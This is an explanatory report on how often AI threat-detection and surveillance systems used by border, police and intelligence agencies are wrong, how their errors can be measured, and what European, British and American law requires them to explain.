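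Relins and Birks's strongest argument is that an assessment can mislead even when every statement in it is correct, because the model has omitted relevant evidence or given some of it too much weight. For example, all 40 references may be accurate, but an analyst who checks only those will miss an uncited report recording that the main source later withdrew his story.

Someone could search the 600 reports only for evidence against the conclusion, which takes less effort than writing a new assessment. Participants in the CETaS research suggested having one AI system challenge another's output in this way. If the second system finds the withdrawn story, an analyst can confirm it in minutes by opening the report. The agency learns much less if the second system finds nothing, because both systems may have missed the same report.

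## How often is a threat detector wrong, and can the agency find out?

Anyone who checks a system's output needs to know roughly how many mistakes to expect. That number depends partly on the system and partly on the base rate of attackers, which is extremely low. Suppose a border agency screens 10 million travellers, 100 of whom are real threats. Its system flags 90% of the threats (its *detection rate*) and 0.1% of everyone else (its *false alarm rate*). It will flag 90 threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are threats.

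The supplier could still truthfully advertise that the system classifies 99.9% of travellers correctly, even though a system that never flagged anyone would classify 99.999% correctly.

### How to get fewer false alarms

A flag changes the odds that a traveller is a threat by a fixed multiple:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

Before a flag, the odds that a traveller is a threat are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.001, or 900, which gives about 1 to 111. That is a big improvement, since an officer now has 10,090 people to check instead of 10 million, and 90 of the 100 threats are among them. But an officer who treats a flagged traveller as a probable attacker will be wrong 99 times in 100.

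The table shows what happens if the agency changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Detection rate rises to 100% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| False alarm rate falls to 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| A second, independent check follows | 81 | 100 | 45% |

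Detecting every threat would barely help, because nearly all the errors are false flags on the millions of innocent travellers. The second check in the last row detects 90% of threats and has a false alarm rate of 1%, ten times the first system's. It still removes 99% of the false flags, but misses nine more threats.

That only works if the two checks make mistakes for different reasons. If both compare names with the same watch list, both will probably flag a traveller who shares a wanted man's name. If the second check confirmed half of the false flags, 5,000 innocent people would still be flagged along with the 81 threats, and only 1.6% of the flags would be right.

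EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, published a similar calculation about air passengers, in which a system flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 other people. If the false alarm rate were a thousand times lower, that system would flag about ten innocent people, and 91% of its flags would be right. EDRi was therefore too pessimistic in calling this a mathematical problem that "cannot be avoided, even with improved accuracy". The agency could also reduce false alarms by using its system on fewer people. If investigators had narrowed the search to 1,000 people, including all 100 threats, the system in the earlier example would flag 90 threats and about one innocent person.

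### Air passengers in Europe

Airlines send European governments a *passenger name record* for each booking, which includes details such as the route, payment method and baggage. Government units compare these records with databases of wanted people and objects and with risk indicators, and staff must review every match by hand. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and staff passed on 0.11% to police and other authorities. For every million passengers, there were 5,900 matches, and reviewers dropped about 4,800 of them, or 81%.

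The Commission presents the small final share as a sign that the systems are well targeted. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* reports that a 2022 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice recalled a similar figure, five wrongly identified people in every six, and argues that the analysis is therefore unsuitable for preventing terrorism. Neither conclusion follows from these numbers. A system that picked passengers at random could also pass on a small share, and discarding five wrong matches for each right one might be a small burden if each takes a minute. To judge the systems, one would have to know how many of the cases passed on led to a real offender, and how many offenders flew without a match.

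Germany publishes some of the figures needed to answer these questions. Its air passenger screening system processed records on 176.9 million passengers in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once, according to the federal government's reply to questions in parliament, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). Database matches produced 242,427 cases for review, and patterns of suspicious travel produced 4,615. Reviewers forwarded 100,406 cases, or about 41%. Officers then arrested 1,556 people and found another 11,263 who were wanted for other measures, including 5,408 for targeted checks.

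Most of the cases passed on (76,204) concerned wanted objects, such as stolen passports. The government has no evaluation of what officers did about them. The Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) shows that it had none for the 67,059 such cases in 2024 either. The civil liberties group Statewatch wrote in *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel* that more than 67,000 people had been flagged and searched "only for no further action to be taken". That treats missing data as evidence of failure, when nobody has counted the outcomes and the success rate could be high or close to zero.

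The German figures also combine the results from databases and patterns after review. A database match finds someone the police already want, while a pattern is supposed to find an offender they do not know about. The government's answers do not include how often the patterns succeed at this, which is the number that matters most for threat detection.

### Faces in London

Live face recognition has much lower false alarm rates. London's Metropolitan Police compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list. In the year to September 2025, it scanned more than three million faces and reported a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about ten false alerts, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The cameras led to 962 arrests in the same period, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). If each arrest came from a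 separate correct alert, at least 99% of the alerts were right. The force's commissioner later put the total for "last year" at 12 false alerts, according to its statement *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

"Right" here means that the camera identified the person correctly. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British privacy group, objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. This objection concerns whom the police put on the list, so a more accurate camera would not resolve it.

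Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that depends on what proportion of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time if the proportion were half, and about 1% of the time if it were 40%. Nobody else can check the Met's claim unless it publishes the ethnic make-up of the crowds.

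A trial by the British Transport Police shows how much the share of alerts that are false depends on the base rate. Its cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces at some of London's busiest stations and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The group called the figures laughable. One false alert in 330,000 faces is about the same rate as the Met's, though one event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. But the share of alerts that were false was 100%, because none were correct. The totals don't show whether nobody on the list walked past or the cameras missed everyone who did.

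### What a test can prove

An agency would rather find out about errors before it uses a system on the public. Suppose it runs *n* trials with innocent people and gets no false alarm. If the true false alarm rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly:

p = 3/n

If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* trials, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below 0.01%, it needs about 30,000 trials without a false alarm. One false alarm in those 30,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.016%, and the agency would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further false alarms, to bring it back to 0.01%.

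A good system can easily fail such a test. One with a true false-alarm rate of 0.005%, half the permitted rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 78% of tests with 30,000 trials. An agency should therefore decide in advance how many further trials it will run after a false alarm. Otherwise it may reject a good system, or keep repeating the test until one run produces no false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand crossings by 3,000 commuters provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials, because a system that wrongly flags a commuter on Monday will probably flag the same person on Tuesday. And trials with office staff provide little evidence of how often the system will be wrong about lorry drivers.

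Detection is harder to test, because agencies have so few known attackers to test on. If a system flags 18 of 20 known attackers, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A system with a true rate of 68% would still flag 18 or more of the 20 about one time in 40, and one with a true rate of 99% would flag 18 or fewer about as rarely. The agency in the example above could not tell whether it was missing one of its 100 threats or 32. Narrowing the uncertainty to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 140 known attackers.

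The 20 known attackers are all people somebody identified, and attackers nobody has identified may behave differently. More cases like these would not fix that, and the range from 68% to 99% covers only chance variation in which attackers were sampled. An agency can add cases by having staff play attackers. This is useful for testing a weapons scanner, because a knife in a tester's bag looks like a knife in an attacker's. It is less useful for a system that looks for suspicious travel, because testers will travel the way they imagine an attacker would.

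Some systems have had no such test. A former UN special rapporteur, quoted by Statewatch, called the travel surveillance software that the UN gives to governments "experimental" and said that it had never had a formal review of its accuracy, even in identifying named individuals.

### The NSA's search for couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran into most of these problems in a project revealed by Edward Snowden's leaks. *SKYNET courier detection via machine learning*, a set of slides from 2012, describes an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers among the users of about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan, based on how they travelled and used their phones. The analysts had seven known couriers. They trained a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on six of them and checked whether it could find the seventh, repeating this for each courier. For comparison,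 they picked 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

If the analysts accepted missing half the couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18%. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* estimated that this would mean about 99,000 false hits among 55 million phones. When they added phones that appeared in the agency's own reports about couriers, the rate fell to 0.008%, which would still mean about 4,400 false hits.

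The detection rate is very imprecise, since finding four couriers out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 18% and 90%. The test also couldn't measure how well the model finds couriers who behave unlike these seven. The analysts had kept only those added phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so the model was partly learning to reproduce the analysts' own idea of how a courier travels. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights data, called the method "ridiculously optimistic" because of how the agency had trained the model, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

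The slides do contain evidence that the model had learned something. Of the 100 phones with the highest scores, six were already under surveillance, compared with 0.13 expected by chance. The other 94 might have belonged to unknown couriers or to salesmen, and the slides don't show which. They describe the results as preliminary and express hope that the model would do well "in the wild". They do not show that anyone used these scores to choose a target, so they do not support the headline about thousands of deaths. Popular Science noted that outsiders did not know whether the NSA had since refined the system, dropped it or put it to use.

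### Why mistakes stay hidden

An agency ought to learn from a system's results once it is in use, but a security service often finds out about neither the system's false alarms nor the threats it missed. A bank, by contrast, finds out whether each of its borrowers defaults.

Whether an agency can identify a false alarm depends on what officers do next. If they stop a man because of a face match, they can usually check his identity against his passport within minutes, so the Met can count its false alerts. If an agency puts someone under surveillance as a possible attacker and he does nothing for two years, he may be innocent, or he may have noticed the surveillance and waited. Successful prevention leaves the same uncertainty, because an officer who turns a traveller away at the border will probably never learn what that traveller would have done.

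Missed threats are harder to discover than false alarms, because officers mostly examine people the system has flagged. The Policing Project's *Understanding AI Risk* describes a weapons detector at an American school that raised 250 false alarms for every verified hit. The same detector missed a student's hunting knife. Staff saw the false alarms every day, but the miss came to light only because someone later used the knife in a stabbing.

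An agency can look for people its system missed by also searching some travellers at random. This works for common offences. If 1% of travellers carry undeclared goods, 1,000 random searches will turn up about ten of them, and the agency can check how many of the ten its system had flagged. But if only 100 of 10 million travellers are threats, it would have to search 100,000 people to expect to find one.

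Without random searches, the records can bias the next version of the system. Suppose 2% of travellers on each of two ferry routes are smuggling, but officers search 1,000 people on one route and 100 on the other. They will find 20 smugglers on the first and two on the second. A model that learns from the number of finds, rather than the share of searches that succeed, will rate the first route ten times as dangerous and send even more officers there. The Policing Project describes the same feedback loop in software that predicts where crime will happen.

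Feedback also goes out of date. The European Commission says that staff have to adapt their indicators quickly when criminals change their behaviour, for example by switching to new routes. In October 2025, Germany was using 83 patterns to screen passengers. Seventeen had been running for more than a year, the oldest since December 2021. An old pattern may still be a good one, but somebody has to check. A drop in the number of hits is not enough to tell, because hits would fall whether smugglers had given up or had learned to avoid the pattern.

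The behaviour of ordinary travellers changes too. If an airline stops selling return tickets on a route, a system that treats one-way tickets as suspicious may flag three times as many people. An agency will notice that, because the queue for secondary examination gets longer. It may not notice if the detection rate falls from 90% to 60%, which in the example would mean 60 correct flags instead of 90, among 10,000 false ones.

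### What an explanation can add

With so little feedback, an explanation may be the only warning that a system relies on something irrelevant. According to an archive entry for the courier slides, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), the slides labelled an Al Jazeera reporter as a member of a terrorist group because of his travel to Peshawar and Lahore. Journalists who cover militants travel to the same places as militants, so anyone who saw that the model relied on those trips could have predicted that it would confuse reporters with couriers, without waiting for confirmed cases that might never come. Accuracy figures from 100,000 random phones would not have revealed this, since hardly any of them would belong to reporters.

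Explanations also help reviewers reject some errors quickly. A database match comes with a simple reason, such as the passenger having the same name as a wanted person. The European Commission mentions this kind of false match, and a reviewer can often dismiss it by comparing dates of birth.

The passenger figures also show that a match can be wrong even when the reason for it is clear. In Germany, 98% of the cases came from databases, where matches are about as easy to explain as they could be, yet reviewers dropped 59% of all cases. The clear reasons helped reviewers catch mistakes the system had already made. The number of mistakes falls only if someone changes the system, for instance by also requiring the date of birth to match, but it could then miss a wanted man whose birth date the airline had recorded wrongly.

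Removing a bad cue may also achieve less than hoped. Suppose explanations reveal that 2,000 of the 10,000 false flags in the opening example come from a quirk in how one airline records payments. Engineers remove the cue and lose no real threats. The system now flags 8,000 innocent people and 90 threats, so 1.1% of its flags are right instead of 0.9%. The change is well worth making for the 2,000 people no longer flagged, but most of the remaining false flags may have sensible explanations. The Commission's examples of risk indicators include a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, and baggage that does not fit the length of the stay. Some innocent people will travel like that every day, and that will be the correct explanation for why they were flagged.

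A separate dispute is whether good test results could make up for having no explanation. Both sides need to know which error rate the tests measured, and on which people.

### How often language models guess

For general-purpose models, there is no single false alarm rate to measure. The nearest published figure is how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

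incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, shared the lowest rate, 4%, on the version of the test that Artificial Analysis launched in October.

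The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly. At a rate of 59%, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly, and give a partial answer or decline on the remaining 16. An analyst would then see 84 full answers, of which 29% were wrong. At a rate of 4%, about two answers would be wrong instead of 24. But a model can also get a low rate by answering few questions correctly and declining most of the others. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, came third on the list with a rate of 8%.

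These differences are large enough to matter when an agency chooses a model, but they do not predict how often the model will be wrong in casework. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recall the established answers to 6,000 factual questions on 42 "economically relevant" topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. An analyst with an intercepted letter is asking about people who appear in no textbook, and the model is given the letter to read. Its likely mistakes are different, such as attributing a remark to the wrong person or treating a rumour in the file as a fact. A model that readily says it cannot recall a point of company law may still overstate what a letter proves.

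The scores also change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier model. The following month, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores even though the models had not changed. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions matched those on the secret ones almost perfectly, which is good evidence that developers had not simply trained their models on the public questions. Both sets contain the same kind of question, however, so the match is not evidence of how the models would perform on a different kind of task.

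An agency could write its own test from closed cases, including some questions that the files do not contain enough information to answer. If a model declined to answer any of 300 such questions, the agency could be 95% confident that it guesses less than 1% of the time on questions of that kind. But closed cases are the ones somebody managed to resolve, so the model may do worse on open ones.

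## What must police and border agencies be able to explain by law?

An agency that has measured how often its system is wrong must still answer for individual decisions, and the law determines how much it must explain and to whom. The main rules in Europe, Britain and the United States require narrower explanations than an account of how a model's weights produced an output. An officer may need instructions for reading a score, a traveller may need a reason she can contest, and a judge may need to see the criteria behind a match. An agency using an opaque model can meet some of these requirements with good test results, but it has difficulty where the law entitles someone to the criteria themselves.

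### What the officer has to understand

The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk many systems that assess the security risk travellers pose, profile suspects, assess the reliability of evidence or pick out faces in a crowd. If the border crossing described at the start were in the EU, a system that scored drivers as security risks would be on the list, but a tool that customs officers used only for administrative work probably would not be.

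Statewatch's *Automating Authority* criticises the Act for letting suppliers assess their own systems and remove them from the high-risk category. This exemption is for systems with a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents. It does not cover any listed system that profiles people, so the supplier of a system that scores travellers could not use it.

Article 13 requires the supplier to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the agency to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known limits, but they must describe its means of explaining an output only "where applicable", so a supplier whose system has none can leave that part out.

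An opaque score could therefore comply. Suppose officers learn from the instructions that 60 of the last 1,000 travellers who scored above 80 were carrying undeclared goods, and that the score is unreliable for people crossing for the first time. An officer could then interpret a driver's score of 85 without knowing why the driver received it.

Article 14, on human oversight, is harder to satisfy in practice. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. An officer who sees no explanation for the system's output can still override it, but the experiments on human and machine teams give little reason to expect the officer to do so in the right cases. Results from exercises with planted errors would be much better evidence of effective oversight than training records, which would show compliance only on paper.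 For systems that identify people at a distance, such as live face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate for police or border work.

The system must also log events automatically, and agencies must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. Even if nobody can explain how the model works, an engineer can rerun the driver's case with one fact changed if the log holds her data, her score and the version of the model. But the Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and if a driver complains after seven months, the agency may already have deleted the record.

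Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). That was six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The amendments moved the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

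| Rule in the AI Act | When it binds police and border agencies |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting that someone will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Since 2 August 2026, on a literal reading |
| Instructions, human oversight, logs and other high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for unchanged systems that public authorities already use | By 2 August 2030 |
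| Large EU databases for borders and policing | By the end of 2030 |

The ban now in force exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. An agency that uses an opaque model to assess a suspect would need to have those facts on file, because it could not show that the model had relied on them.

### What the driver can demand

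Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). A refusal of entry would be significant enough, but a ten-minute search of her car might not be.

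The right is to an explanation of the decision, which need not include how the model works. Suppose a high score leads an officer to check the driver's papers, and he refuses her entry because her visa has expired. He can fully explain the refusal, even though nobody knows why the score was high. If he refuses her because of the score alone, the score is the main element of the decision, and "the computer rated you 85" is hardly a meaningful explanation. An agency can therefore use an opaque model and still comply, as long as its officers base their decisions on facts they have checked themselves. A note of those facts, written at the time, would be evidence that they did.

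BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. According to a legal commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 is unlikely to have much practical effect, partly because it exists alongside an older right in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already grants the same right.

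A more basic obstacle in police work is that the driver may never learn that an AI system was involved. Most organisations that use an Annex III system to help make decisions about people have to tell them so. For law enforcement, the Act refers instead to Article 13 of the EU's police data directive, as the Austrian regulator RTR notes in *Deployer obligations*. That article allows governments to delay, limit or omit information that would obstruct an investigation. EU or national law can also restrict the right to an explanation.

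It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 has taken effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which reproduces the text from before the amendments, gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, they did not change its date. But the postponed part includes the rule that makes an Annex III system "high-risk". The right depends on that category, so it may not cover any such system before December 2027. The literal reading is defensible, but an agency whose score was already in use could also cite the transitional rule and claim that it has until 2030.

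The best guide to what "meaningful" requires is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that under the GDPR she could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

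An opaque model can produce that kind of explanation. An agency could tell the air passenger described earlier, "With a return ticket you would have scored 30, and we search people who score 40 or more." This is short and true, and the passenger can challenge it. The agency only has to rerun the model and keep the result. An attribution would be riskier evidence, because the words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, and two sound attribution methods can rank the same facts differently.

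The court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A judge could handle a police supplier's secrets in the same way. But the case concerned a phone customer's credit score, and the customer's right came from a phrase in the GDPR, "meaningful information about the logic involved", that is missing from the right of access in the police data directive. The judgment may influence how courts read Article 86, but it does not bind them to give suspects the same right.

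A decision may still fall under the rules on automated decisions even if a human signs it. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a credit-scoring case, the EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The police data directive also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. If judges read it the same way, a border agency whose officers follow the score almost every time could not escape the restriction by arguing that an officer made the final choice.

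### What a judge has to be able to examine

The Court of Justice came closest to ruling out opaque models in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), its 2022 judgment on air passenger records. The directive on these records lets governments check passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this wording excludes machine-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. Passengers could then lose their right to an effective remedy in court, especially if they wanted to argue that the match was discriminatory.

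The court's concern about opacity applies equally to a network that is trained once and then frozen, because fixing its 15,301 weights does not make them easier to read. A government might still fairly argue that the court's sentence about self-learning systems does not cover such a network, since it does not change its own criteria.

Using such a network would also make it hard to comply with the rest of the judgment. The passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to go to court, although the agency may withhold the criteria from her at that stage. If she does go to court, both she and the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works, unless state security is at stake, in which case only the judge must be able to. The closest thing a frozen network has to criteria is its weights, and a judge who examined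 them could not tell whether the network had treated nationality as a warning sign.

A written list of indicators would satisfy the court if the agency could give the reason for each one and show when staff last reviewed it. The agency could use machine learning to find candidate indicators, provided that people then chose which ones to use and fixed the list. Staff who review a match may pass it on only if they find grounds for reasonable suspicion. The criteria must take account of facts both for and against the passenger.

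The judgment interprets one directive and does not directly govern a score for drivers at a land border. But the right to an effective remedy applies throughout EU law, so a driver's lawyer could make the same argument about opacity.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court raised a similar concern in February 2023, in a case about police software that links information from separate databases. Police in Hesse were using a product from the American company Palantir, and Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar analysis. The court found both states' provisions unconstitutional because they allowed intrusive analysis to prevent crime without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. It warned that the state could lose control of learning systems, and that these systems could generate far-reaching assumptions about a person that would be hard to check. These remarks concerned what the loosely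 worded laws would have permitted and were not findings about a learning system in use in Hesse.

The court did not forbid such systems, but it held that the more a method intrudes on people, the stricter the conditions for using it must be. It also held that legislators can make a method less intrusive by limiting the data and the kinds of analysis, for example by excluding learning systems. However well its opaque model performed in tests, a German police force would therefore need a statute that specifies the permitted data and methods, the danger that justifies the analysis, and safeguards for people the police have no reason to suspect.

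### What a force has to find out for itself

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered a police system that its own users could not inspect. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's trials of live face recognition in Cardiff. He won partly because the rules left officers too much choice over whom to put on a watch list and where to use the cameras. He also won because British public bodies must give proper thought to equality in their work, and the force had never tried to establish whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex.

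The supplier, citing commercial confidentiality, had refused to reveal details that an expert witness needed to assess the software. The judges found this understandable but held that the force still had to meet its own duty, which was "non-delegable". They were also not persuaded that it was enough for an officer to check each match before anyone acted on it. The force had some figures on its alerts, but it had deleted the data on everyone who did not trigger one, so nobody could work out how often the cameras wrongly flagged each group.

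The court did not find that the software was biased or require the force to obtain an explanation of how the software worked. A force could meet its equality duty while using an opaque model if it, or an independent laboratory, tested the model on enough people from each group. Britain's National Physical Laboratory later ran such tests for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Its 2023 report found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the higher match thresholds, but more false matches for Black people when the threshold was low. The finding of no significant difference therefore covers only the tested software at the higher thresholds, and a force that lowers the threshold can no longer rely on it.

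A force has the most power to obtain such evidence before it signs a contract. *Decoding Transparency* (2026), from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), lists vendor restrictions among the common obstacles to openness in policing and recommends transparency clauses in contracts. After *Bridges*, the most useful clause for a British force would be a right to have outsiders test the product and to publish the results.

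The Metropolitan Police has since won the judicial review of its own use of live face recognition. The claimants argued mainly that the force's policy gave officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras. Every force still has a duty to look for bias.

### American agencies may test instead of explaining

American border officers can carry out routine searches without suspicion, so they ordinarily need no reason for choosing the driver's car. The main rule on AI for civilian agencies is *Memo 25-21* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It does not cover national security systems. The memo encourages agencies to prefer models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible", but its minimum safeguards do not require agencies to explain individual outputs.

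Those safeguards apply to high-impact AI. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a human review and an appeal.

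A completely opaque commercial model could meet OMB's requirements. If the agency has no access to the model, OMB requires it to test from outside, for instance by querying the model and observing the outputs, or by sending the vendor test data and getting back the results. Querying the model gives better evidence, because an agency that lets the vendor run the test has to trust the vendor's figures. With either method, OMB accepts a measured error rate, whereas the Court of Justice wanted criteria that a judge could examine.

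The appeal is the weak point for an opaque system, because a reviewer who sees only the number the first officer saw has no better basis for a decision. If the system has wrongly attributed someone else's customs offence to the driver, the reviewer can correct the error quickly, but only if the reviewer or the driver knows that the offence was among the inputs. A list of the data used would make the appeal useful, and an agency can produce one for any model.

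OMB's 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required agencies to assess differences in performance between demographic groups. Its replacement does not repeat this requirement, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out. Impact assessments must still cover civil rights and describe data on protected groups, but an American agency might comply with the new memo without making the comparison that South Wales Police had failed to make.

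### How Homeland Security applied the rules

The memo's requirements depend on whether an agency classes its own system as high-impact. The memo presumes that many police and immigration uses qualify, including face recognition and risk assessments of individuals. An agency can rebut the presumption by finding that the output is not "a principal basis" for a decision or action. Of its 238 uses, DHS rated 55 as high-impact and rebutted the presumption for another 49, which it listed as presumed high-impact "but determined not", according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts*.

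Froude blames the wording, which she says lets an agency argue that an output is not a principal basis for a decision if a person makes the final call. The memo leaves less room for that argument than she suggests, because a system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The agency therefore has to look at what the reviewer relies on, not just whether there is one.

One of the 49 is ELITE, which ICE uses to find people it may deport. DHS says the tool extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and that officers validate each lead before acting. That is a reasonable defence for a single address, which an officer can compare with the record it came from. But Tech Policy Press reports that ELITE also helps ICE decide which neighbourhoods to raid. If officers go where the addresses cluster on a map, the tool's output is much closer to a principal basis for the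 raid. Checking each address would also not reveal people or places the tool had wrongly left out.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system. DHS published its update in July. FedScoop found that the department had filled in most of the missing information on high-impact uses, but some records now contained less detail. CBP downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of each such decision, as far as law and government policy allow, so the blank entry does not meet the requirement unless DHS has published its reasons elsewhere.

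ICE moved a number plate reader back to "pilot" status and deleted its safeguard entries. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards only if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. According to the department, the reader had been operational since September 2025.

Even a complete entry may contain little evidence. Mobile Fortify, the face recognition app, is listed as high-impact. EconoTimes reports that when asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, DHS answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" and gave no results or error rate. ICE stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. CBP may have tested them thoroughly, but a British court applying *Bridges* would want to know whether ICE had seen the test results before its agents began scanning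 faces.

The same outlet reports that in February the GAO found the required information in the January inventory. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, who judged the inventory much more harshly in October, considered whether the public could use it to assess the risks of particular systems. Both findings can be right, because an agency can complete every required field without publishing any test results. The inventories have also been incomplete. ICE was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public list contained 23, according to records obtained in a lawsuit and described by Lawfare.

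DHS has since given itself more discretion over its use of AI. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reported that a directive in force since September allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans. One ban covers improper large-scale monitoring of individuals and predictions of their future behaviour. In the same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify potential crime and fraud in advance. ICE told Wilkinson that it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

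Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer can lift a ban with no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, which offers some protection. OMB also lets chief AI officers waive its safeguards for high-impact systems, but it requires a written assessment of the system, a report to OMB within 30 days, yearly recertification and, in most cases, a public summary. Those conditions cover waivers of OMB's own safeguards, but the ban on large-scale monitoring and prediction is in DHS's directive, so DHS could argue that it may lift the ban without meeting any of them.

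## Who can check an intelligence agency that uses a system it cannot explain?

Many of the rules for police and border agencies do not apply to national security work. OMB's memo does not cover national security systems, and the EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for national security. Intelligence agencies also work in secret, so the people they watch seldom find out enough to complain. That leaves the agencies' own lawyers and a small group of judges, inspectors and legislators to check the AI systems.

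Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this problem a "double black box". The outer box is official secrecy, and the inner one is an AI system whose output even its users cannot explain. She developed the argument in a 2025 book and summarised it in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, traces the idea to an article she published in 2018.

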